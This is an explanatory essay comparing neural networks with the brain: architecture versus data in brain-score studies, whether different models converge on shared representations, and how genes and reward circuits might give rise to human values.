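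A convolutional network with random weights can partly match the brain because each filter still measures how strongly some small pattern is present at each place in the picture, and the next layer combines measurements from neighbouring places. These combinations carry useful information because neighbouring places in photographs usually belong to the same object or surface. To test this explanation, the experimenters rearranged the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a patch. The predictions got worse, and enlarging the last layer helped less. Removing the nonlinear step also made the predictions much worse, and extra width then didn't help at all.

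The networks were untrained, but the regression still learned from brain recordings, and a very wide layer gives it a very large number of random features to draw on. Width alone can't explain the result, since equally wide transformers did worse. Convolution seems to produce features that are useful for predicting brain activity, but this doesn't show that the untrained network sorts images as the brain does. ScienceBlog reports that a simple classifier using the best untrained network's features was far worse than AlexNet at recognising types of scene. So the link that Yamins and colleagues found between how well a network recognises things and how well it predicts the brain does not hold for every network.

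*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) makes a stronger claim for architecture. An evolutionary search produced convolutional designs that, with random weights, matched brain recordings better than pretrained classifiers did on both regression and representational similarity. But the search kept the designs that best matched the recordings, so brain data shaped these networks even though their weights were never trained. The result shows that an architecture can hold a good deal of information about how the brain responds, but not that one chosen for other reasons will.

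### Does the regression do the work?

A high brain score may come as much from the regression as from the network. In Gokce and colleagues' comparison, the linear map from a network to one person's brain region had 230 million weights on average, about ten times as many as a small vision transformer. Conwell and colleagues found that many of their 224 models predicted the brain equally well even though the models' representations clearly differed, and they suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible.

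Testing on new images prevents the regression from simply memorising responses, but the regression can still find a small brain-like part of a network and ignore the rest. Probes on language models have the same weakness. Scores also depend partly on the size of the neuroscientists' dataset. When Gokce and colleagues used more images to fit the map, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of images, and the gain was larger than from either better pretraining or further training on brain data.

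Höfling and colleagues compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second clips. For most brain regions, several very different networks scored too close to the best one to distinguish from it. With regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. Taken at face value, this would mean nothing remains to explain about how those regions respond.

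Höfling and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses the relations between regions. Suppose that activity in one person's V4 has a similarity of 0.3 with another person's V1, 0.6 with the other person's V4 and 0.4 with the other person's IT. A network layer that scores 0.6 on V4 does as well as another person's V4 on the usual test. But if the same layer scores 0.7 on V1 and 0.2 on IT, its pattern across the three regions has zero correlation with that of the real V4. Höfling and colleagues found that these patterns are very stable from one person to the next, but that even top-ranked networks often fail to reproduce them. Networks that had tied on the usual test scored very differently on this one.

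This weakens the case for data as well as for architecture. If very different networks can get similar scores on the usual measures, then equal scores for transformers and convolutional networks are poor evidence that they represent images in the same way. Höfling and colleagues suggest that a high score may be enough if the goal is to predict neural responses, but that claiming a network computes what the brain computes requires stronger evidence.

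Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide some of that evidence by reversing the usual regression, which predicts brain activity from network activity. They split each network's activity into *dimensions*, combinations of units that vary independently of one another, and predicted each dimension from the brain activity of eight people looking at 872 photographs. A dimension with no counterpart in the brain gets a low score here, whereas the usual regression can give it no weight.

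They also measured how well other networks predicted each dimension. The networks in one set of 19 had different architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, but had all learned to classify the same photographs. Most dimensions were specific to one network, and the brain did not share them. A small number appeared in nearly all the networks, and these were by far the most brain-like. Hardly any brain-like dimensions were limited to a few designs, which is evidence that they don't require a particular architecture. The results held when the experimenters paired single dimensions with single brain responses instead of using regression, so they don't depend on regression's flexibility.

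When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most widely shared dimensions of each network, the match between dissimilarity matrices did not fall and on average rose slightly. This shows how coarse the measurement is. Five dimensions can separate people from food and animals from buildings, but they can't hold every distinction that matters to us. A network could match the visual cortex very well by this measure and still respond the same way to a boy throwing a ball for a dog and a boy throwing a stone at it.

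### Changing one factor at a time

Most comparisons use networks that other people trained for other purposes, so design, data and objective tend to vary together. Raugel and colleagues avoided this by training their own. They used DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer from Meta, in several sizes. Four of them had the same 1.7 billion training images and the same number of training steps:

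| Version | Layers | Weights | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 12 | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 24 | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 32 | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The scores are low because they average over all voxels, including many that hardly respond to pictures. In the best voxel, the correlation for an even larger version reached 0.45. The differences in the table are reliable but small. Increasing the number of weights fiftyfold raised the score by about a tenth, while training roughly tripled the score of the largest version.

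To isolate the effect of the data, they trained three copies of the Large version on 10 million images each. One copy was trained on ordinary photographs, another on microscope images of cells, and the third on satellite images. All three became more brain-like with training, so some of what a network learns from cells or satellite images also helps predict how a person's brain responds to everyday scenes. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs scored highest in every region they examined, from V1 to the prefrontal cortex.

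The obvious explanation is that human brains have also learned from scenes like these. The comparison may also have given the first copy an advantage. The people in the scanner were looking at ordinary photographs, so the first copy was the only one tested on the kind of image it had trained on. Raugel and colleagues point out that recording people while they look at other kinds of image would help to distinguish between these explanations.

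Because these networks are all transformers, comparing them can't show the effects of design differences other than depth and width. To study those effects, Raugel and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of seven other vision models, including convolutional networks and transformers with various objectives. The untrained versions' scores varied widely between designs, while the trained versions' scores were higher and closer together.

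Gokce and colleagues traced how this convergence happens, using more than 600 models and eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They fitted curves of the form

S = E − A(X + c)<sup>−α</sup>

where S is the brain score and X is the amount of training data, computation or weights. The other letters are constants. E is the level that the score approaches as X grows, and α sets how fast it gets there. If α were 0.5 and c negligible, quadrupling the training data would halve the remaining distance to E. A network at 0.3 with a limit of 0.5 would rise to 0.4, and after another quadrupling to 0.45. In all eight datasets the scores levelled off in this way, and extra training images raised them more than extra weights did.

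With few training images, CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network modelled on the visual cortex, scored well, while transformers lagged behind. With more training, the gaps between designs narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024), found that fully convolutional networks were already more brain-like before training, and that a small transformer needed significantly more training steps to reach the same level. The transformers in Bencomo and colleagues' handwriting experiment likewise caught up after earlier training.

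Gokce and colleagues think the levelling off reflects the pretraining rather than a limit set by the architecture, because further training on brain recordings raised the scores again, often even on recordings from other laboratories and other kinds of scanner. But the gain was tiny. A small transformer's score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. This shows that the plateau isn't an absolute ceiling, but not that a different kind of training would take the same design much further. Unexpectedly, the transformer usually gained the most from brain recordings, while two convolutional networks gained little or nothing, possibly because a design that starts out less brain-like is easier to make more brain-like.

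### Early areas and later areas

The studies that favour data and those that favour architecture mostly looked at networks at different stages of training. Conwell and colleagues compared trained networks, in which the differences between designs have largely disappeared, while Kazemian and colleagues compared untrained networks, in which those differences are largest. Gokce and colleagues' curves connect these two stages, and both findings can be correct.

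The match also depends on the brain area. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) confirms an older finding that early visual areas best match a network's first layers, while areas further forward that respond to objects and people best match its deepest layers. Early layers mostly represent edges, textures and brightness, and convolution can capture much of this without any training. But nothing in an untrained network makes it respond similarly to a white cat and a black dog. It has to learn to do so from pictures or from another signal that groups them together.

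Raugel and colleagues measured when in training a network came to resemble each brain region, by finding the point at which it reached half its final score for that region. This point came early for V1 and V2 and much later for the prefrontal cortex. The farther a region was from V1, the later the point came (correlation 0.91). Larger networks also had their main advantage in the regions that took longest, so the amount of training and the size of the network both matter most there.

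Chen and Bonner's untrained networks fit this account too. Networks with different random weights shared some dimensions, but these were much less brain-like than those shared by trained networks. In the deep layers, the shared dimensions of untrained networks mostly followed broad changes in brightness across the picture. The shared dimensions of trained networks grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food, and their correlation with the meaning of captions people wrote for the photographs was 0.37, compared with 0.05 for untrained networks.

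Some results fit less well. Kazemian and colleagues' untrained networks rivalled AlexNet in monkey IT, a late visual area, but fell well short of it in the corresponding human areas. ScienceBlog suggests that meaning and feedback from other regions play a larger part in the human responses, which is plausible but untested. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched human V1 better than a trained copy did, as expected if the match with early areas depends mainly on architecture. But networks whose accuracy at classifying pictures ranged from 10 to 75 per cent could not be distinguished by how well they matched IT. The untrained network's correlation with V1 was only 0.053, so neither result is strong evidence.

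The claim that design stops mattering also may hold only for the kinds of networks that were compared. As Chen and Bonner acknowledge, these are conventional networks that computer-vision researchers built and trained on natural images. Nobody publishes a design that can't learn to recognise photographs. More training brings brain scores closer together among the designs that survive this selection, but designs whose scores would have stayed far apart may never have been included.

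## Whether different networks learn the same concepts

If trained networks of different designs predict the visual cortex about equally well, they may also resemble one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that they become more alike as they improve. It holds that networks with different objectives, training data and even kinds of input, such as pictures and text, are converging on a single statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a sleeping dog and the sentence "A dog is asleep on the porch" are like two shadows of the same event, so on this hypothesis a network that learns enough from either kind of input should learn much the same representation.

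Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on a thousand photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 standard tasks represented the photographs more like one another than weak models did. They then gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' Wikipedia captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented similarly belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented similarly. This overlap increased when the captions were more detailed.

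These comparisons varied the data and the kind of input much more than the architecture. Of the 78 vision models, 61 were convolutional networks from one family and the other 17 were transformers. In the comparison of pictures with captions, every model was a transformer.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence:

- *Many tasks.* Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only separates indoor from outdoor photographs could rely on brightness, but one that must also name the objects and describe what people are doing could not.
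- *Large capacity.* If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to compute it. Small networks of different designs may each have to settle for a different approximation.
- *A bias to simplicity.* A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but its preference for simple functions makes it likely to find the same simple solution as other large networks.

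If Huh and colleagues are right, architecture will matter less as models improve. One design might still need more data or computation than another, but both would eventually learn the same concepts. They note that their argument strictly holds only when each kind of input carries all the information about an event, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They add that networks built for one narrow task may not converge, and that researchers may be producing similar networks because they use the same hardware and share the aim of imitating people.

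### Two measures of agreement

The dispute over this hypothesis depends on how researchers measure agreement. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. For inputs i and j, subtract each unit's average activity, multiply the matching entries of the two patterns and add up the products. The result, Kᵢⱼ, is large and positive when the patterns are similar. Let Lᵢⱼ be the same quantity for the other network. Then

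CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional. It is a close relative of the dissimilarity matrices that researchers use to compare networks with brains.

The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score compares two networks using only each input's nearest neighbours, the k other inputs that produce the most similar activity in a given network. The score is the fraction of an input's k neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs.

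Suppose two networks have a single unit each, with this activity:

| Scene | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| A boy kicks a dog | 0 | 10 |
| A boy kicks a cat | 1 | 11 |
| A vet operates on a dog | 10 | 0 |
| A vet operates on a cat | 11 | 1 |
| A cook chops onions | 20 | 20 |
| A cook chops carrots | 21 | 21 |

With k = 1, every scene has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score is 1. CKA is only 0.25 because the larger distances differ between the networks. The kicks are half as far from the cooking in network B as in network A.

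To interpret either number, we need to know what unrelated networks would score. Each list contains k of the n − 1 other inputs, so if the lists are unrelated, each of network A's k neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on network B's list. The expected score is therefore the same, which is 1/5, or 0.2, for the six scenes. CKA would also average 0.2 if we randomly shuffled network B's six numbers, so 0.25 is hardly better than chance.

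Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024 for pictures and captions, which gives a chance level of 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Their highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level, but at that score the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours.

### Why large networks look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can rise with network size even when the networks being compared have nothing in common. One reason is that any unit in one network has some accidental correlation with any unit in another, and wider networks have more of these correlations. CKA in effect adds up their squares, so positive and negative ones don't cancel.

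Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after shuffling as

√(r<sub>A</sub> r<sub>B</sub>) / (n − 1)

where r is a layer's *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which its activity varies. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 10 would average about 0.01, and two with an effective dimension of 200 would average about 0.2. The neighbour score's chance level doesn't depend on width at all.

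Deeper networks can also appear more similar by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they find a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s becomes

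(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. They called this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

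In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation that treats a representation as a sum of attributes, such as "animal", "pain" and "outdoors", plus noise. The same attributes apply to a scene in every model, but each model weights them differently. Two scenes that share nearly all their attributes will be close together in any good model. If they share only a few, the distance between them depends on the weights and can vary between models.

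Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The noise seems to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times as common would have a tenth of the noise. If this also holds for events, models will agree least about unusual forms of cruelty.

### Does the correction hide agreement?

Unlike CKA, the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues examined these two differences separately in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026). For each network, they linked all the inputs into a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins them with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This score covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. After the shuffling correction,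 it still generally rose with model capability. When they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The same happened with nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues replied in October that the tree adds little. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the networks shared. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but not clearly more often in larger models, so the tree is weak evidence of global convergence.

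Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can hide global agreement. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 and 0.20/0.70 = 0.29, so the large model now looks less similar. In the first LLaMA family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 with size into one of −0.85. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

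Even agreement about neighbours depends on the number of inputs tested. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the neighbour score collapses on much larger sets of inputs if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest to a sleeping dog may simply be other dogs. Among a million, they may all be brown dogs on porches, and models can give different weight to the colour and the porch. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the score stayed nearly stable in some of Shi and colleagues' tests. The models seem to share coarse groupings more than fine ones, and coarse groupings may well not separate a vet holding down a dog from a boy doing the same.

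### Before and after the decision

Two models could represent a question in the same way but process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families. They defined the start of each model's decision stage as the earliest layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. In the main group of 14 models, average CKA between models was 0.875 before the decision stage and 0.274 after it. They concluded that models share a way of encoding questions but not a way of reasoning about them.

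Usama and Chang did not apply the shuffling correction, and each model has more than a thousand units per layer, so their CKA scores are probably too high. But this bias is unlikely to explain the drop, because both averages come from the same models and questions. The formula for chance CKA implies that the earlier layers would need an effective dimension about 480 higher than the later ones to produce a gap of 0.6.

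Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Part of the drop may also reflect how the models word an answer rather than how they reach it, because the last layers help prepare the next token and these models have different vocabularies.

The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If the models were converging on reality, they should be more alike on the easy questions, but this happened only in mathematics (0.89 on easy questions and 0.76 on hard ones). Usama and Chang suggest that few methods of calculation give the right answer, so models that succeed at mathematics have to work in similar ways.

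Their most surprising result is that networks with random weights had a higher CKA score (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Width could inflate both CKA scores, but it can't explain why the neighbour score was also higher for random networks, at 0.592 against 0.435. With k = 5 and 800 questions, the neighbour score's chance level is only 5/799, or about 0.006. Untrained transformers probably respond to the same superficial properties of a question, such as its length or its repeated words. Shuffling wouldn't remove this resemblance, because it is real even though it isn't learned. A comparison therefore needs both baselines, since shuffling gives the score expected from unrelated networks and untrained networks give the score the architecture produces without training.

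Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared trained and untrained versions of two transformers, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and got a different result:

| Measure, middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

CKA was again higher for untrained networks. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few units with very large activity, which dominate the sums in trained networks. The neighbour score, which is less sensitive to such units, was higher after training, contrary to Usama and Chang's result. The conflict may come from the inputs, since Usama and Chang recorded activity at the last token of long questions, while Cárdenas Piepereit averaged it over the tokens of short words and phrases. Until someone runs both tests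 on the same inputs, we can't tell how much of the agreement between transformers comes from learning and how much from their common design.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66 per cent of the time when applied to another model, though always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. They then erased the information that the probe relied on. This changed 1.5 per cent of answers when they used only the five questions that all 14 models had got right, and 5.5 per cent when they used the 224 that at least ten had got right.

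So the models hardly used this information, but they may not have needed it. A model could represent how difficult a question is without using that difficulty to choose between the answers. The result doesn't show that models leave shared concepts such as "animal" or "pain" unused.

### Matching single features

Researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder* to find out which distinctions two networks share, because overall scores don't show this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a *dictionary*. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as digits or names of nationalities.

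Using this method, Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.74 between a transformer and Mamba, and 0.76 between two transformers. Even two dictionaries trained on the *same* transformer had a correlation of only 0.81. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 therefore seems to come from the method, some from training a second model, and only about 0.02 from the change of architecture. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 3 of the transformer's 12 usually had its match around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. Unlike the transformer, Mamba often stored information about a word at the position of the next word.

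This is the best evidence here that architecture makes little difference to what a language model represents, although most matches for complex features had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.8.

A later comparison of Mamba with a transformer is weaker evidence than its main result suggests. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features aligned with a transformer feature. They scored each pair of features by how often both were active, as a share of the tokens on which either was active. The best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, a cut-off they took from the data. Even the best pair was active together on only 41 per cent of those tokens. They also had no chance baseline, which they needed because choosing the best of 32,768 candidates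 for each feature will raise the score, just as searching many layers does.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary of features on four small transformers from different developers. It explained 80.3 per cent of the variation in their activity on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries. A description written for a feature in one model also applied to the others. However, the training rewarded reconstructing each model's activity from another's features, so it encouraged some of this agreement.

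*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) partly tests whether different networks learn the same concepts, because it added one model only after the shared dictionary was finished. For the same input, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features, and the model added later matched the others just as well. A network that needed a very different set of features should have fitted the finished dictionary badly.

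What these studies show depends on what counts as the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three tests, each with its own score: whether two features point in the same direction in a layer's activity, are active on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the output. They prove that two features can be active on exactly the same inputs and yet point in unrelated directions.

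The comparisons of Mamba with transformers matched features by when they were active, so a good match does not establish that a feature does the same job in both models. In a simple case where the output depends linearly on the layer, the similarity of two features' effects is the similarity of their activity multiplied by the similarity of the changes their directions cause in the output. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the similarity of the effects is only 0.09.

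Cárdenas Piepereit tested effects directly by moving activity between models, using a small network trained to translate one model's middle-layer activity into another's. For three pairs of left-to-right transformers, the translation identified the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent by chance. It did no better than chance for FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions.

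Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activity into the receiving model while it wrote an answer, and checked whether the text matched the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, this worked in 7 of 30 trials, and never when the activity came from the wrong question. This was the one positive result, and it is only just statistically significant. The insertion had no effect in the two pairs where Mistral was the receiving model, although the translations into Mistral had been just as accurate. Mistral might use the information differently, or replacing the activity at one position in one layer might have been too small a change.

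### The same neighbours but different concepts

Two networks can agree about which inputs are alike without sharing a concept. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state is active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". A list of the inputs that activate the state can't show which is right. Landau and Keren argue that we also have to look at how the rest of the system uses the state. Two networks that agree about which examples are cruel share a concept of cruelty only if they also extend the distinction to new cases in the same way and use it in the same way.

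Suppose two networks are given a story in which a woman asks in her will for a vet to put down her healthy dog so that it can be buried with her, and he does so painlessly. People disagree about whether this is cruel. If both networks represent the story as most similar to the same ten others, about vets putting down old dogs, shelters killing strays and people making odd requests for their funerals, its neighbour score is 1, the maximum.

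Each network also has a feature that is active when stories describe cruelty, and uses it to predict how the characters will react. The feature responds to pain in network A and to the loss of a life worth living in network B. Most stories about cruelty to animals include both, as when a man beats a dog to death.

If we change one detail of the story, so that someone next door offers the dog a good home before the vet arrives, the feature becomes more active in network B, and the model predicts that the woman's sister will be furious with the vet. Network A's prediction stays the same, because the dog still feels no pain. The changed story may keep the same ten neighbours in both networks, so the neighbour score could remain perfect even though the networks differ on whether the vet did anything cruel.

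## How much of human values is built in

A network can learn the concept of cruelty without becoming averse to cruelty, but most people have both. If genes specify the aversion in detail, a network that learns only from human text may be missing most of what makes people care about one another. If genes supply only some rewards and a way of learning, a machine with similar rewards and a similar way of learning might develop the aversion too.

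### What genes can't point to

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner defended the second view. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argued that genes can't directly give people values about learned concepts such as death or family. The argument has five steps:

1. A person's genes do not change in response to what the person learns.
2. Babies have no concept of death. The cortex probably starts with roughly random connections and builds its concepts from experience.
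3. Which neurons come to represent death therefore depends on learning and differs from person to person.
4. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to wire a fear circuit to those neurons, so that it became active when a person thought about death and not otherwise.
5. Genes can't do this, so they can only set up simpler things, such as learning rules, rewards and circuits attached to the senses.

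The senses are an exception because their nerve cells are in predictable places. Genes could build a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to the cells leading from the eye and have it trigger a reward. But a detector for "I am thinking about my family" would have no predictable place to connect to. Turner compares this to a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees and has to write the code that will count the trees in the system's picture of the world before training starts, without knowing which units will represent a tree.

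The third step is open to doubt, because the brain's layout is partly predictable. The word area, for example, forms in much the same place in most readers. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and we can't tell from the area's location which of them will respond to "yacht".

Turner also points out that the cortex develops very differently in people born blind. A circuit that detected thoughts about people in a fixed place would presumably fail in them, yet they care about other people. This argument is weakened by a 2009 study in which Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe found that people born blind use the same regions as sighted people when they think about what somebody else believes. In August 2022 Turner put the chance that genes have access to several such mental events at 3 per cent. By October 2024 Turner had raised the estimate to 30 per cent, because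 AI researchers had developed gradient routing, a way of training a network so that it learns chosen things in chosen parts.

The conclusion also applies only to *direct* specification. A critical review published with Turner's argument points out that animals had circuits for fear and hunger long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals these circuits produce, so its concepts may become tied to the circuits as they form. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can make the heart beat faster. Turner agreed that the original argument should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes access to abstract concepts.

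### How rewards could grow into values

Turner and Quintin Pope proposed *shard theory* in 2022 to explain how people come to care about things their genes can't specify. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* summarises their main example, a baby who likes juice.

A baby happens to grab a juice pouch and gets some in her mouth. An innate circuit responds to the sugar with a reward, which strengthens whatever was going on in her brain just before, including the impulse to grab. The next time a pouch is in front of her, she is more likely to reach for it. Later she gets juice after crawling to it, and the reward strengthens that too. Once she has learned to keep track of objects she can't see, the reward also strengthens thoughts about where the pouch might be. Eventually, when something reminds her of juice, she favours plans that lead to it. Pope and Turner call each of these influences,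 which affect her decisions only in certain contexts, a *shard*.

A simple rule from machine learning works in a similar way. Each option has a score h, and the learner chooses it with a probability proportional to e<sup>h</sup>. If she chooses option a, which had probability pₐ, and receives reward r, then

hₐ ← hₐ + αr(1 − pₐ)

and the score of every other option b falls by αr times its own probability. Suppose that at the kitchen table the baby is equally likely to grab the pouch or a spoon, so that both scores are 0. If α and r are both 1 and she grabs the pouch, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and her chance of grabbing the pouch next time rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If she has separate scores for the bath, they stay the same.

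The brain's rule is surely more complicated, but this one shows how reward can differ from what the learner wants. The reward changes the scores that her later choices depend on, so she can come to want juice without ever thinking about reward.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, applies the same account to friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time together or tell a joke.

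On this theory, the brain's architecture and learning rules let a child form concepts and credit earlier thoughts for later rewards. The reward circuits determine which events strengthen thoughts, but the thoughts available to be strengthened depend on the child's experience. In 2023, Pope told the AI safety podcast AXRP that genes give the cortex some structure at birth, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour.

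The theory does not explain how to find a shard in a brain or how many a person has. It also does not predict which of the thoughts before a reward will grow stronger, and this matters a great deal for values. Suppose a girl makes her friend smile by mocking their classmate Ruth. The reward could strengthen "cheer up my friend", "tell jokes" or "make fun of Ruth". Unless later experience separates these, something about the way she learns must determine which one grows stronger.

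### A small part that steers a large one

Shard theory owes much to Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, includes the cortex and learns from scratch. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

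Byrnes uses this division to explain why people and squirrels want different things even though their cortexes learn in roughly similar ways. In simplified terms, the human brainstem rewards high social status, and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. Likewise, the same artificial learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the rewards and data it receives.

A system that learns from scratch can still have built-in structure. A convolutional network's architecture lets it partly match the visual cortex even with random weights. Byrnes counts such a network as learning from scratch, because its initial weights contain nothing learned. He thinks the large-scale wiring of the human cortex is likewise mostly innate, and that it biases each region towards learning certain kinds of pattern.

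He also expects the innate circuits to be more intricate than Pope and Turner suggest by calling them "crude". The Asterisk article *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* takes a similar view. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution had probably built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

Like Turner, Byrnes holds that genes can't attach a reaction to a learned concept. For example, mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Genes can't use the visual cortex to detect such shapes, because nobody could predict which of its neurons will respond to them, if any do. The brainstem therefore processes signals from the eyes separately from the cortex.

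### How a crude detector can anchor a concept

People fear spiders that they have only heard about, so a detector attached to the eyes can't fully explain the fear. The brain has to connect a large, unlabelled store of learned concepts to the right innate reactions, which Byrnes calls a *symbol grounding problem* in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

His solution starts with a brainstem circuit that reacts to small skittering things. It makes mistakes, reacting to centipedes and missing a venomous spider that keeps still. When it fires, it makes the person tense and pulls her attention to whatever set it off. Another part of the brain, probably in or near the amygdala, learns to predict the tension from what the cortex is representing. Because her attention is now on the spider and not on the song in her head, the prediction becomes attached to the concept of a spider. From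 then on, hearing "there's one behind you" can make her tense before she sees anything.

Young geese may do something similar when they imprint on their mother. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes suggests that a simple visual detector trains a "mother" predictor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and that the training then stops permanently. The detector is crude enough that goslings can imprint on a box or a boot. So the tendency to follow something is innate, but its target depends on what the goslings see in those three hours.

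Byrnes gives a similar explanation for small children's fear of strangers. Innate circuits detect a nearby adult and produce fear unless the cortex predicts that the situation is safe. After a stranger has played with the child for a while and nothing bad has happened, the cortex makes that prediction and the fear goes away. He presents both accounts as sketches of how such circuits could work and is not sure that either is right.

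Compassion is harder to explain, because no sense organ detects what another person feels. Byrnes proposes that the brain represents "his stomach is getting punched" and "my stomach is getting punched" in partly overlapping ways, so that watching the punch produces a weak version of the cringe of being hit. An innate circuit could respond to this signal with distress if the onlooker likes the victim and with pleasure if she hates him. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but considers the particular social circuits much more speculative.

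If he is broadly right, genes can influence values about learned concepts without locating the concepts. But their influence will be strongest where the crude signals are present. Killing a healthy dog painlessly, for example, doesn't trigger a detector for screams or cringing. Anyone who thinks the killing is cruel must have extended the concept of cruelty in some other way, perhaps through other people's anger or an argument about what the dog lost.

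### The evidence from twins

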